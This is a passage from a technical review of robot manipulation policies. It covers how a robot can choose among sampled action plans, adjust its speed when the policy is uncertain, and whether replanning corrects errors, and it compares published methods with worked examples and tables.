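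The filter helped more often than it hurt. Over ten combinations of simulated task and training data, it raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% for one type of network and from 79.3% to 81.2% for another. Rosasco and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, following the plan with the lowest density. Average success with the first network fell to 71.6%, and success on Tool Hang, the assembly task from robomimic, fell to 7%, so outliers were usually bad plans. The filter helped most on precise tasks and on tasks with demonstrations from less skilled people, where the policy has more bad examples to imitate.

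Filtering plans by comparing whole trajectories instead of one action gave 84.2%, slightly worse than using no filter. Whole trajectories have so many dimensions that 100 samples are too few to estimate where plans cluster.

On a real arm, KDPE beat the ordinary policy in all four tests, but only by one to three successes in each. Altogether it succeeded in 144 of 210 attempts and the ordinary policy in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. KDPE does add little computing time. Drawing 99 more samples added 13 milliseconds to a 77-millisecond prediction, and calculating the densities added 3 more.

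Rosasco and colleagues point out that a rare plan can also help a robot recover. If an arm has stalled in an unfamiliar position and 95 of 100 sampled plans would keep it there, the filter discards the five that would move it.

### Scoring a plan with the model's own probabilities

Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST (a version of π0), generate actions the way a language model generates text. Each action is a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. The model assigns a probability to every token on the list at each position, so a natural rule is to follow the sampled plan with the highest total probability.

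Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that choosing the sample with the highest probability under the model has limited value. Models fine-tuned on a task often give nearly all the probability to one choice, so repeated samples come out the same. The paper's method, MG-Select, instead measures how much the instruction or the arm's state influences the model's predictions.

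The software runs the model once with all its inputs and once with the instruction, the arm's state or both hidden. For each token position, it compares the full prediction *P* with the masked prediction *Q*:

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*)

Suppose two tokens are equally probable when the instruction is hidden. If including the instruction raises the probability of one of them to 0.9, the divergence is 0.51, compared with 0.02 for a rise to 0.6. MG-Select adds up the divergences over the first five tokens, which describe the broad shape of the motion, and follows the candidate with the highest sum.

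The formula compares two sets of predictions and ignores which token the candidate contains. A candidate that includes the token with probability 0.1 still gets 0.51 for that position. Every candidate gets the same score at the first position, and later scores differ only because a candidate's earlier tokens change what the model predicts next. A high score therefore means that the candidate's earlier tokens led to confident predictions from the model.

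On 24 RoboCasa tasks, MG-Select raised π0-FAST's success rate from 40.2% to 43.7%. Jang and colleagues then trained the model with some inputs randomly hidden, so that it would make sensible masked predictions, and success with selection reached 48.1%. The training helped even without selection, especially on the eight pick-and-place tasks, where it accounted for 11.5 of the 14 points gained. Selecting plans by plain probability worked nearly as well as using the masked comparison, with 46.8% success against 48.1% on all 24 tasks.

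Sampling more than four candidates made little difference. The retrained model succeeded 43.8% of the time with one sample, 48.1% with four, 46.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 64. On a real arm handling unfamiliar objects, a version of π0-FAST without this extra training succeeded in 17 of 32 attempts by itself and in 23 of 32 with MG-Select.

### A second opinion from the same network

Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 don't assign probabilities to tokens when they generate a chunk. Token Probability Bucketing (TokenPB) adds this ability in training. The action part of the network learns to generate chunks as usual, while the vision-language part learns to predict a coarse, tokenized version of the demonstrated chunk.

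When the robot runs, the policy samples 16 chunks and the software converts each into tokens. The vision-language part then scores each chunk by the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities. A chunk whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 scores −0.77. One with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 scores lower, at −1.07, because a single implausible token outweighs two very plausible ones. Unlike MG-Select, TokenPB rates the tokens in the plan.

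Zhao and colleagues compared one sample with the best of 16 from the same trained network, so the difference comes from selection alone. Across three models, selection raised success by an average of 2.7 points on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and 17.1 points on four real two-arm tasks, such as hanging up cups and clearing a table. The gain was larger on the real tasks mostly because the models failed more often there to begin with. Selection cut the average failure rate from 5.0% to 2.3% on LIBERO, a reduction of about half, and from 42% to 25% on the real tasks, a reduction of about two fifths. With new instructions and arrangements of objects, the average gain on the real robots was 16.4 points.

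The score reflects how often demonstrators took an action, so it favours the most common action over the best one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the image limits this problem, because demonstrations from similar scenes contain detours where an obstacle requires them. In cluttered RoboTwin scenes, robots using TokenPB retried after a failed movement more often than robots using single samples. On one task, the share that hit something before grasping the bottle fell from 46% with single samples to 3% with TokenPB. If the demonstrations contain no suitable action, the score is meaningless.

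Scoring 64 plans added less than 0.2 seconds, because the network processes the images only once.

### More randomness when the model is unsure

KDPE and TokenPB reduce the randomness in the robot's actions, whereas *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) increases it when the model is uncertain. *SCALE* needs no extra samples or training, and it applies to VLAs that produce tokens. These models normally use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

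SCALE calculates an uncertainty *u* for each token by comparing the model's probabilities with two extremes. In one, nearly all the probability is on the top token, with a small amount *ε* shared among the rest. In the other, all *V* tokens are equally probable. *u* is the divergence from the first minus the divergence from the second. SCALE then samples the token at a temperature of *T*₀/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>), where *T*₀ is the maximum temperature. A temperature near zero is effectively greedy decoding, and a higher one makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

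Choi and colleagues describe *u* as capturing both how strongly the model prefers its top token and how widely it spreads the remaining probability. Writing out the formula shows that the second part drops out. If *p* is the top token's probability,

*u* = (1 − *p*) ln((*V* − 1)/*ε*) − ln *V* − *p* ln(1 − *ε*)

The score *u* depends only on the top probability *p*, so two predictions with the same *p* get the same score however the remaining probability is spread. In the paper's comparison, *u* still worked better than *p*, with 63.3% against 56.0% on LIBERO's Long tasks, probably because its formula makes the temperature change more sharply with *p*. With 256 tokens and *ε* = 0.001, a top probability of 0.9 gives about 1% of the maximum temperature, 0.5 gives 66% and 0.3 gives 96%. Using 1 − *p* directly would give 10%, 50% and 70%.

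SCALE also uses the same score to adjust the image encoder's attention for the next image, widening it if the average uncertainty rises above its recent level and narrowing it if the uncertainty falls. In one simulated attempt, the ordinary model attended to a microwave door and missed the mug, while the wider attention covered the mug and the robot grasped it. On the Long tasks, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 52.7% to 58.0% with adaptive sampling alone, to 56.0% with adaptive attention alone and to 63.3% with both. The researchers tuned SCALE on these tasks, but the same settings also worked elsewhere. On three real-world tasks, success rose from 36.1% to 55.6% for OpenVLA and from 72.2% to 86.1% for π0-FAST, over 72 attempts each.

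Both more and less randomness can help, depending on the original policy. KDPE reduces randomness in a policy that picks its plans at random, while SCALE adds it to one that never varies. Constant randomness lowered π0-FAST's LIBERO success rate from 91.2% to 84.3%, while SCALE raised it from 91.2% to 93.0%.

### Learning from successes and failures

A typical, probable plan can still fail, so a robot can also score plans with a learned verifier, a separate network trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small verifier on recorded rollouts labelled only as successes or failures. The verifier estimates how much more often a plan occurs in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

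Most moments in a rollout are of little use for training, because the robot moves through free space in much the same way whether it later succeeds or fails. DIVER therefore gives more weight to moments when the policy is more uncertain. To measure uncertainty at each recorded moment, it samples several plans and compares how much the policy's internal representations of them differ. With typical settings, a moment with uncertainty one standard deviation above the rollout's average would get *e*², or about seven, times the weight of a moment one standard deviation below.

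Park and colleagues gave several selection rules the same 16 plans on 18 RoboCasa tasks.

| Success (%) | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 32.2 | 43.1 |
| Random choice | 33.0 | 44.1 |
| KDPE | 35.0 | 43.3 |
| MG-Select | 28.6 | 51.3 |
| Verifier with all moments weighted equally | 34.9 | 50.6 |
| DIVER | 38.1 | 54.7 |

A random choice should do as well as a single sample, so its lead of about one point suggests roughly how large the noise is. KDPE's gain with π0.5 is smaller than that lead. MG-Select helped one policy considerably and hurt the other, perhaps because Jang and colleagues designed it for models that produce tokens. DIVER did best with both policies, but it had 30 practice episodes per task to learn from, while KDPE and MG-Select had none.

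On four real-world tasks, DIVER raised π0.5's success rate from 58.3% to 71.9% over 96 attempts. It scored a set of plans in about a millisecond. A large vision-language model that judged the plans' simulated outcomes took 743 milliseconds and chose slightly worse plans.

DIVER scores the policy's internal representation of a plan, so it can miss anything that this representation leaves out. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier a depth image as well as an ordinary one, because two grasps a few millimetres apart can look identical in an ordinary image. Before scoring an action, the verifier writes out its reasoning about where the gripper will be relative to the object and whether the action brings the task closer to completion. It learns from pairs of actions in which one makes better progress than the other. On SimplerEnv, it raised OpenVLA's success rate by 18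 percentage points.

### Choosing a plan and its length together

The execution horizon can depend on which plan the robot follows. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed PICES, which chooses the plan and the horizon together. It draws three samples of starting noise, makes a slightly altered copy of each, and has the policy turn all six into chunks in one batch. It then measures how much the alteration changed each future action. If a small change in the noise changes an action a lot, PICES treats that action as unreliable.

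The software averages this sensitivity over the first few actions of each chunk and drops any chunk whose average is above the median. Each remaining chunk's horizon ends just before the first later action whose sensitivity exceeds that chunk's starting average. The robot follows the chunk with the longest horizon.

Here is an example in which the starting average covers two actions.

| Sensitivity of action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Horizon |
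|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Chunk B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Chunk C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | dropped |

The robot executes seven actions of chunk B, although chunk A is more stable at every step. The limit on instability is set from the start of each chunk, so a chunk that starts out unstable gets a looser limit. As in AAC, the horizon depends on how stability changes within a chunk, not on its overall level.

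PICES mainly saves computation. On SimplerEnv, GR00T N1.7 with PICES succeeded in 68.7% of rollouts and made 18.6 predictions per successful attempt. Replanning after every action gave 68.5% with 46.8 predictions, and replanning after every two actions gave 68.3% with 26.6. Drawing more candidates hardly affected success, which stayed between 67.3% and 69.0% as their number rose from one to nine.

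Choosing better among samples could in principle achieve more. Lee and colleagues compared sampled chunks with recorded robot motions and picked the best of four in hindsight. The best chunk's average error over eight actions was slightly lower than a single random sample's error over one action. PICES has no recorded motion to compare against when it chooses, and its sensitivity score is only a rough substitute.

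### What even a perfect choice cannot do

Suppose each sampled plan is good with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *N* plans are bad with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>, so a perfect selector finds a good one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>

| Chance that one plan is good | *N* = 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
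| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection helps most when the policy is often right but unreliable. If a task requires five good decisions in a row and each sampled plan has an 80% chance of being good, the robot succeeds in 33% of attempts with one sample per decision. With four samples per decision and a selector that always picks a good plan when there is one, it would succeed in 99%.

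A policy's average success rate doesn't show how much it could gain from choosing among sampled plans. Two policies might both average 50%, one with a 50% chance in every situation and the other always succeeding in half of the situations and never in the rest. With eight samples, a perfect selector would raise the first to 99.6% and leave the second at 50%.

Real samples are also far from independent. If each plan has a 10% chance of success, a perfect selector choosing among eight independent plans succeeds 57% of the time. That falls to 19% if the policy produces eight copies of the same plan 80% of the time and eight independent plans otherwise. The convergence that Jang and colleagues describe may be one reason MG-Select gained so little beyond four samples.

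Favouring samples that agree with the previous plan can make a robot reject good ones. If each new sample has a 10% chance of being good, a robot that replans five times has a 41% chance of drawing at least one good plan. But if the robot is already following a bad plan and favours agreement with it, it will tend to reject the good plan for being different.

Several experiments seem to match the bottom row of the table. With π0, none of the selection rules that Park and colleagues tested produced a success on RoboCasa's navigation tasks. A success rate of zero doesn't prove that *p* is zero, however. π0.5 also scored 0% on those tasks with one sample, but 15% with DIVER and with MG-Select. In Choi and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA never succeeded on the LIBERO-PRO tasks where objects have swapped places, whether it used greedy decoding, any of three kinds of random sampling, or SCALE.

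## Should a robot slow down when its policy is uncertain?

The control software can change how fast a robot moves, whichever plan it follows. Most research on robot speed aims to finish tasks faster than the people who demonstrated them. Two of the resulting methods speed the robot up where the policy's samples differ most. That is surprising, because people slow down for delicate work and it sounds sensible for an uncertain robot to do the same.

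### Moving slowly, taking small steps and waiting

Moving more slowly along the same path gives the policy more images on the way only if it keeps replanning at the same time intervals. Suppose a gripper is 8 cm from a cup, moves at 10 cm per second and replans every 0.8 seconds. It reaches the cup without getting another image. At half speed, it would get one image halfway there, but it would also get one there at full speed if it replanned every 0.4 seconds.

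A robot that takes smaller steps moves more slowly and covers less distance between images. In *HiPolicy*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a policy to predict a fine, a medium and a coarse version of its plan. Each version has eight actions, and the robot always executes 15 actions per second, so it gets a new image every 0.53 seconds. The arm covers less distance in that time when it uses the fine actions.

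The arm stops while it waits for the computer, but its surroundings keep changing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives the time for one VLA prediction as 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the motor controllers need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Without new targets, the controllers hold the last position, even when the arm should yield to a push.

Slower motion can make such waits unnecessary, because each chunk lasts longer. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how fast a robot can move without running out of actions. If a prediction takes 0.3 seconds and the policy predicts 32 actions, four of which overlap with the next chunk, each action must last at least 0.3/28 seconds, or about 11 milliseconds.

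### What stretching a chunk changes

To halve the speed, the software can insert new targets between the old ones. If the gripper's targets are at 0, 10, 30 and 40 mm, inserting midpoints gives 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 and 40 mm. For a speed factor *v*, the target at tick *t* is

*A*<sub>n</sub> + (*vt* − *n*)(*A*<sub>n+1</sub> − *A*<sub>n</sub>)

where *n* is *vt* rounded down. If the actions are shifts instead of positions, here 10, 20 and 10 mm, the software splits each shift into two halves.

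Stretching a chunk also changes the forces. A motion *x*(*t*) becomes *x*(*vt*), which has *v* times the speed and *v*² times the acceleration. Accelerating the arm and its load therefore takes a quarter of the force at half speed and four times the force at double speed. Arachchige and colleagues saw a simulated robot throw a can out of its workspace when it moved at higher speeds. Slowing down does not always help, though. An object thrown at half speed travels roughly a quarter as far, and a tea bag on a string swings at the same rate however slowly the arm moves.

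Changing the robot's speed also changes how closely the arm follows its targets. With a simple controller, the arm trails a moving target by a distance proportional to its speed. If it trails by 15 mm at 10 cm per second, it trails by 7.5 mm at 5 cm per second. A policy that copies an operator's commands learns to aim ahead by the amount that suited the original speed. SAIL therefore trains its policy on the positions the arm reached, and uses a stiffer controller to follow them. When Arachchige and colleagues trained their sped-up system on the operator's commands instead, success at fitting a nut over a peg fell from 86% to 31%.

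### Slower robots can fail more often

In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) slowed an unmodified policy on four real tasks, including stacking cubes and pouring almonds. At its original speed, the policy succeeded in 93.8% of 80 attempts. They then compared their own method with slowing every action equally.

| Requested speed | Equal slowing: actual speed | Success (%) | FreeSpeed: actual speed | Success (%) |
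|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.57× | 82.5 | 0.68× | 96.2 |
| 0.3× | 0.37× | 66.2 | 0.47× | 93.8 |
| 0.2× | 0.25× | 55.0 | 0.40× | 90.0 |

FreeSpeed succeeded in 90.0% of attempts at 0.40 times the original speed, while equal slowing succeeded in 66.2% at 0.37 times. The speeds were close, so slowing the robot less doesn't fully explain FreeSpeed's higher success rate.

FreeSpeed uses the sharpest change of direction within a chunk. If successive movements differ by an angle *θ*, the measure is *I* = 1 − cos *θ*, and the software multiplies each movement by

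*f* = *f*<sub>c</sub> + (*f*<sub>s</sub> − *f*<sub>c</sub>)e<sup>−50*I*</sup>

On a straight path, *f* equals *f*<sub>s</sub>, which is close or equal to the requested speed. Around a sharp turn, *f* approaches *f*<sub>c</sub>, which is 1 or closer to 1 than *f*<sub>s</sub> is. If the requested speed is double, *f* is 1.8 on a straight path, 1.37 with a 10-degree turn and 1.04 with a 20-degree turn.

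Directions changed most around grasping and placing, so FreeSpeed slows the robot least at those moments, which is the opposite of slowing down for delicate work. Before the next image, the arm may even travel further than the policy planned, because the steps get longer while their number stays the same.

FreeSpeed probably succeeds because it keeps the policy's input similar to what it received in training. When a robot moves slowly, its images lie closer together along the path than they did in training. The real-robot policy received eight successive observations, which would show unusually little movement at slow speed. This can't be the whole explanation, since FreeSpeed also beat equal slowing in simulation with π0.5, which received a single observation. Policies already tend to slow down where their demonstrators did, a pattern that Nie and colleagues use to decide when to replan.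 Slowing such motion further might make it resemble a pause, after which some policies barely move.

FreeSpeed also works for faster motion. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts at 1.75 times the original speed, while skipping actions succeeded in 77.5% at 1.69 times. FreeSpeed's average success rate over six requested speeds was 94.0%. Actual speeds on individual tasks ranged from 0.38 to 1.97 times the original.

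### Does disagreement call for care or allow haste?

AAC and DVAC both shorten chunks when the policy's predictions vary more, so that the robot gets a new image sooner. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue instead that high action entropy marks the parts of a task that a robot can safely speed up, because people move in similar ways when they need precision and vary their movements when they don't.

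They first train a policy on the original demonstrations and have it sample many chunks at every recorded moment. They then calculate the entropy of all the actions predicted for each moment, including those from chunks that began earlier. A clustering algorithm labels the low-entropy stretches as precise. They shorten the demonstrations by skipping frames, skipping more outside the precise stretches, and train a new policy on the result. Entropy therefore sets the speed before the robot is deployed, not during an attempt.

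On 11 simulated tasks, DemoSpeedup made a policy based on Action Chunking with Transformers 2.1 times as fast. The policy succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 70% at its original speed. Skipping every other predicted action lowered success to 62%. On five real tasks, two types of policy together succeeded in 203 of 320 attempts with DemoSpeedup, compared with 176 without it, and took roughly half the time.

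In simulation, Guo and colleagues also compared entropy with a rule that kept the motion slower for a fixed time around every new contact or release. Over four combinations of task and policy, success averaged 32% with entropy and 25% with the contact rule. Entropy could also identify delicate movements between contacts, such as withdrawing the gripper without knocking over a plate.

HiPolicy applies the same reasoning while the robot is running. It samples 100 plans, which adds only two milliseconds to a prediction. Like AAC, it treats the samples as Gaussian, but it calculates the entropy of each action component separately. The robot takes the finest steps if the average entropy over the whole plan is below −6.0, and the coarsest if it is above −5.5. Samples at the upper threshold scatter only 1.65 times as widely as samples at the lower one.

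When a real arm put vegetables on a plate, entropy was high while the gripper approached them and low while it picked them up. On five simulated tasks, moving faster at high entropy shortened the average attempt from 139 steps to 100 but lowered success from 45% to 41%. In a separate test, thresholds that favoured coarse steps gave 37% success in 75 steps, while those that favoured fine steps gave 47% in 143. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the reverse rule or a random choice of step size, so these results are better evidence of how speed affects success than of whether entropy is a useful signal.

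### How both readings can be right

Samples can differ because many paths would work or because the policy is uncertain which one will. Suppose the sampled positions scatter by 20 mm as the gripper crosses open space, where an error of 50 mm would do no harm. At the cup's handle they scatter by 4 mm, but the grasp tolerates only 3 mm. Entropy is lower at the handle, yet the plan is more likely to fail there. The risk of failure depends on the spread relative to the task's tolerance, which none of these entropy formulas includes.

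The methods also measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Response to a high value |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | Rise in the samples' spread within a chunk | Replan before the rise |
| DVAC | Changes in one plan while the network refines it | Replan sooner |
| HiPolicy | Average spread over the whole plan | Take larger steps |
| DemoSpeedup | Spread at each recorded moment | Skip more frames |

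AAC and HiPolicy can therefore agree about the same chunk. Suppose both measured entropy the same way and got −7 for each of the first three actions and −5.5 for each of the next five. The average is −6.06, so HiPolicy would take its finest steps. AAC would replan after the third action, just before the sharpest rise. If the entropy were −5 throughout, HiPolicy would take its coarsest steps, and AAC's entropy rule would not trigger replanning because the entropy never rises.

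DVAC's result is harder to reconcile with HiPolicy's. DVAC found higher variance while the robot grasped and placed objects, whereas HiPolicy found less spread during precise movements. These findings conflict because a network's estimates of its plan should generally change more when its finished plans vary more. The gripper command may explain part of the conflict, since uncertainty about when to open or close the gripper could raise the variance even if the arm's path is certain. The experiments also used different policies and tasks.

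A rule that works in familiar scenes can fail in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a transparent cup increases the scatter at the handle from 4 to 7 mm. The policy is now less certain about the grasp, but this 1.75-fold increase is enough to move HiPolicy from its finest steps to its coarsest. HiPolicy's experiments don't test this case because they used tasks on which the policy had trained.

Low entropy is also ambiguous, because a stuck policy can produce it. In Chen and colleagues' study, stuck policies produced samples with about a sixth of the usual variance, which would lower HiPolicy's entropy by about 0.9. A drop that large could move a robot from the coarsest steps to the finest after it had stopped making progress. *STEP* (2026) instead uses the robot's velocity to decide when to add small movements that keep it from getting stuck.

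### Setting speed without measuring entropy

SAIL switches between a fast and a slow setting. One version of its rule uses the slow setting when the policy is about to open or close the gripper. Another uses it during complex stretches of motion, which are found by approximating each demonstrated path with straight segments and looking for clusters of short segments. The policy then learns to predict, along with each action, whether that action belongs to a complex stretch.

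The slow setting helped most on precise tasks. It raised SAIL's success rate from 64% to 86% for fitting a nut over a peg and from 44% to 72% for putting away a mug. It made little difference on three easier tasks. On the peg task, the slow setting also removed most of the time saved. A successful attempt took 6.4 seconds with it and 2.5 seconds without it, compared with 7.6 seconds for an ordinary diffusion policy. On seven real tasks, the complete system succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts, compared with 34 for a sped-up diffusion policy. SAIL's slow setting never goes below the demonstrated speed, so these results support slowing a sped-up robot at critical moments but don't show whether a robot already moving at the demonstrated speed should slow down.

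*SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second network to choose its speed. Every ten steps, the network picks a speed *v* from a fixed list. It gets a reward proportional to *v*² and another for completing the task, and learns by trial and error which speeds work at each stage. On six tasks, the robot became more than 2.4 times as fast. It generally kept its success rate much better than with a constant increase in speed, though the rate was slightly lower on the real robot, where the researchers had less time for training.

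The learned speeds vary with the physics of the task. When pouring almonds, the robot opened the lid quickly, poured slowly and then sped up again, finishing in 200 steps instead of 500. When disposing of a tea bag, it was slower while grasping a tag on a swinging string, but still moved at twice the demonstrated speed. It threw the bag away at four times that speed.

AutoSpeed learns speed and motion together. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpeed*, prepare several versions of each demonstrated chunk, for example at 0.8 to 2.2 times the original speed. They do this by writing the motion as a sum of cosine waves and reading off those waves at new times. Each version has the same number of actions, so a faster one reaches further into the future. The policy then trains on the version with the lowest cost:

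*J* = *E*/(*w* + ln *h*)

*E* is the policy's prediction error, *h* is the number of original time steps the version covers, and *w* is a constant that adjusts the preference for speed. If *w* is 1 and a chunk has 20 actions, the denominator is 4.0 at the original speed and 4.7 at double speed. The faster version therefore scores better unless its error is more than 17% higher than the original's.

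AutoSpeed slows down where the error grows quickly for actions further ahead, much as AAC replans where disagreement rises. The overall level of error doesn't affect the choice, because AutoSpeed still picks the same version if every version's error doubles. Hu and colleagues report that AutoSpeed's learned speeds were a better guide to easy stages, such as returning the arm to its resting position, than DemoSpeedup's entropy was. On four real tasks, AutoSpeed made the robot about 1.78 times as fast on average, and the success rate rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the task.

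### No direct test of slowing for uncertainty

There is very little evidence that a robot should slow down when its policy is uncertain. None of these experiments tested whether dropping below the demonstrated speed in response to uncertainty raised success. FreeSpeed compares nine speed-control methods, and only three of them can run slower than the demonstrations. AutoSpeed comes closest to such a test because it can learn to move more slowly where actions are hard to predict, but its experiments compare complete policies, so they don't show what the slower motion contributed.

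*Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) tests a rule for stopping when uncertainty is high, which gives some idea of how often a rule for slowing down would act. In 1,000 simulated attempts at pushing a T-shaped block, the policy succeeded 62.7% of the time. The researchers then excluded every attempt in which a chunk's uncertainty crossed a strict threshold. Success among the remaining attempts was 91.0%, but the rule had excluded 87.8% of all attempts. These figures imply that a robot that slowed down at the same threshold would do so in nearly nine out of ten attempts, although about 59% of those would have succeeded without slowing.

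Slowing down also has a clear disadvantage when objects move, as on the conveyor belt, where a higher action rate raised success. A fair test would compare slowing at uncertain moments with slowing at random ones, keeping the average speed and the time between images the same. Near people, slowing down also makes collisions less dangerous, whether or not it helps the task succeed, because an arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

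## Does replanning correct an error that has already been made?

Suppose one slightly wrong action leaves a gripper 5 mm to the left of its path towards a cup. If the robot keeps executing its chunk, the remaining actions don't adjust for the mistake. If it replans, the policy gets an image of the gripper's actual position and could steer back. The case for shortening chunks at uncertain moments depends heavily on the policy steering back. A new image can also show that the cup has moved, but when objects stay put, a shorter chunk mainly gives the policy a chance to correct the robot's own errors.

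A policy trained by imitation may not be able to make such corrections. If the demonstrator never drifts 5 mm to the left, the training data contains no example of recovering from that drift. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured what happens to an error after a robot makes it.

### One wrong action, two ways to continue

Goyal starts a simulated robot from a known state and adds a small random shift to the position part of one action. The shift is as large as the policy's typical prediction error. In the open-loop test, the robot then replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy replans after every action.

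Each disturbed run has an undisturbed partner that starts from the same state. In the closed-loop test, both runs use the same random numbers to generate their plans, so they don't separate merely because the policy drew different noise. If *d*<sub>j</sub> is the distance between the two runs after *j* steps, Goyal fits a straight line to its logarithm:

ln *d*<sub>j</sub> ≈ *α* + *λj*

The slope *λ* is the rate at which the runs separate. It is positive if the error grows and negative if it shrinks. Goyal averages the slope over eight disturbed runs and sorts the states into three classes:

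- **Stable:** the error clearly shrinks.
- **Unstable:** the error clearly grows.
- **Unresolved:** the rate is too close to zero, or too uncertain, to tell.

Goyal describes the minimum rate for a clear change as the rate that would double or halve the separation over the measuring window. For 24 steps, that is 0.029 (ln 2/24). The published counts don't fit this rule, because a quarter of the rates in the lift demonstrations were 0.035 or higher, yet only 22% passed the minimum. The counts fit a constant minimum of 0.043 (ln 2/16) for every window. At that rate, an error becomes 2.8 times as large over 24 steps and 1.4 times as large over eight.

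The twelve simulated tasks include four each from robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa. The robomimic tasks include lifting a cube and Tool Hang. MimicGen adapts human demonstrations to new object positions, and the RoboCasa tasks are set in kitchens. GR00T N1.5 controlled the robot in the kitchen tasks, and a separate diffusion policy controlled it in each of six others. Goyal had no policy for the remaining two MimicGen tasks, so the closed-loop results cover ten tasks.

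### Errors rarely shrink

Stable states were rare in both tests. In the open-loop test, at most 5.5% of the states in any set were stable over 24 steps, while 3.2 to 31.3% were unstable. In the closed-loop test, 3 to 88 states per task were stable, compared with hundreds that were not.

Most states were unresolved, usually because the rate was close to zero. These states can still be unsafe, since an error that stays at 5 mm can cause a missed grasp. Errors would persist like this if the actions were shifts, which add up, rather than target positions.

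Errors tended to grow faster in tasks that need more precision. At the median rates in the robomimic demonstrations, an error would grow over 24 steps by about 25% when the robot moves a can and by almost 90% in the Tool Hang task. Zhang and colleagues prove that long chunks limit errors, but their proof assumes that the effects of a mistake fade at a fixed rate, and these measurements give little support for that assumption.

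### Eight steps or 24?

In the open-loop results for states from the demonstrations, the share of unstable states depends heavily on how long Goyal follows the two runs.

| Share of states (%) | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee (MimicGen) | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
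| Open a cabinet (RoboCasa) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 74.4 |

The two runs typically separate quickly during the first few steps and then stay about the same distance apart. Suppose the separation grows steadily from 1 to 2 mm over eight steps and then stays at 2 mm. The fitted growth rate is 0.087 per step over eight steps but only 0.023 over 24, so the same state is classified as unstable over the short window and unresolved over the long one.

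The lenient minimum for short windows also raises the unstable share. For the policy's own plans on the lift task, 86% of the eight-step rates passed this minimum, but only a little over half would have passed the doubling rule that Goyal describes.

A robot that executes short chunks may stop each one while the latest error is still growing. Goyal suggests that frequent chunk boundaries could repeatedly expose the robot to this early growth. The experiment can't test this because each run includes only one injected error.

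A straight-line fit can also miss a correction. If the separation rises from 1 to 2 mm over eight steps and then falls back to 1 mm by step 24, the fitted rate is −0.009, and the state counts as unresolved even though the policy has halved the error since its peak. The small number of stable states may therefore understate how many errors replanning corrects.

### When should a robot shorten its chunk?

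Goyal combines the two tests to show what each pair of outcomes implies for the choice between continuing a chunk and replanning.

| | Error shrinks with replanning | Unresolved with replanning | Error grows with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error shrinks without replanning** | Little reason to shorten | No clear preference | Continuing may be better |
| **Unresolved without replanning** | Shortening may help | No clear preference | Shortening may add growth |
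| **Error grows without replanning** | Shorten the chunk | Shortening may stop the growth but not correct the error | Shortening alone doesn't solve the problem |

Shortening a chunk helps most when replanning turns a growing error into a shrinking one (bottom left), but almost no errors fell into this class in any of the three suites. Errors that grew without replanning usually became unresolved or kept growing with it.

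How often replanning stops the growth is less certain. For the diffusion policies, the open-loop rates cover eight steps, the length of their action chunks, while the closed-loop rates cover 24. Some errors may seem to stop growing only because the closed-loop window is longer. GR00T's results don't have this problem, because both of its windows are 24 steps. Its bottom-left class was also nearly empty.

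Goyal also trained a network to predict the separation rates from camera images and the robot's joint readings. In the demonstrations, it often distinguished stable from unstable open-loop states well but estimated the exact rate much less accurately. On Tool Hang, the correlation between predicted and measured rates at the policy's replanning points was 0.63 for open-loop execution and 0.24 with replanning. The closed-loop rate also depends on how the policy will respond to the error, which may be hard to tell from the scene. But the closed-loop rate was easier to predict on three of the six tasks compared.

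### Separate paths can still reach the cup

Goyal measures how far two runs separate and doesn't test whether an injected error makes the task fail. Two runs can separate without either failing. If the disturbed robot follows the same path two steps behind the other, there is a measured gap for as long as they keep moving. If it goes round the other side of an obstacle, the gap can be large even though both runs reach the cup.

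The task's tolerance for error also matters. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper is within 2 mm of the right place. A 1 mm error that grows to 2.8 mm would cause a miss, and replanning could prevent that miss just by keeping the error at 1 mm.

A single author ran the experiment entirely in simulation. In its closed-loop test, the policy replans after every action, so the results may not apply to a robot that shortens its chunks from 16 actions to eight.

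### Shorter horizons can raise success

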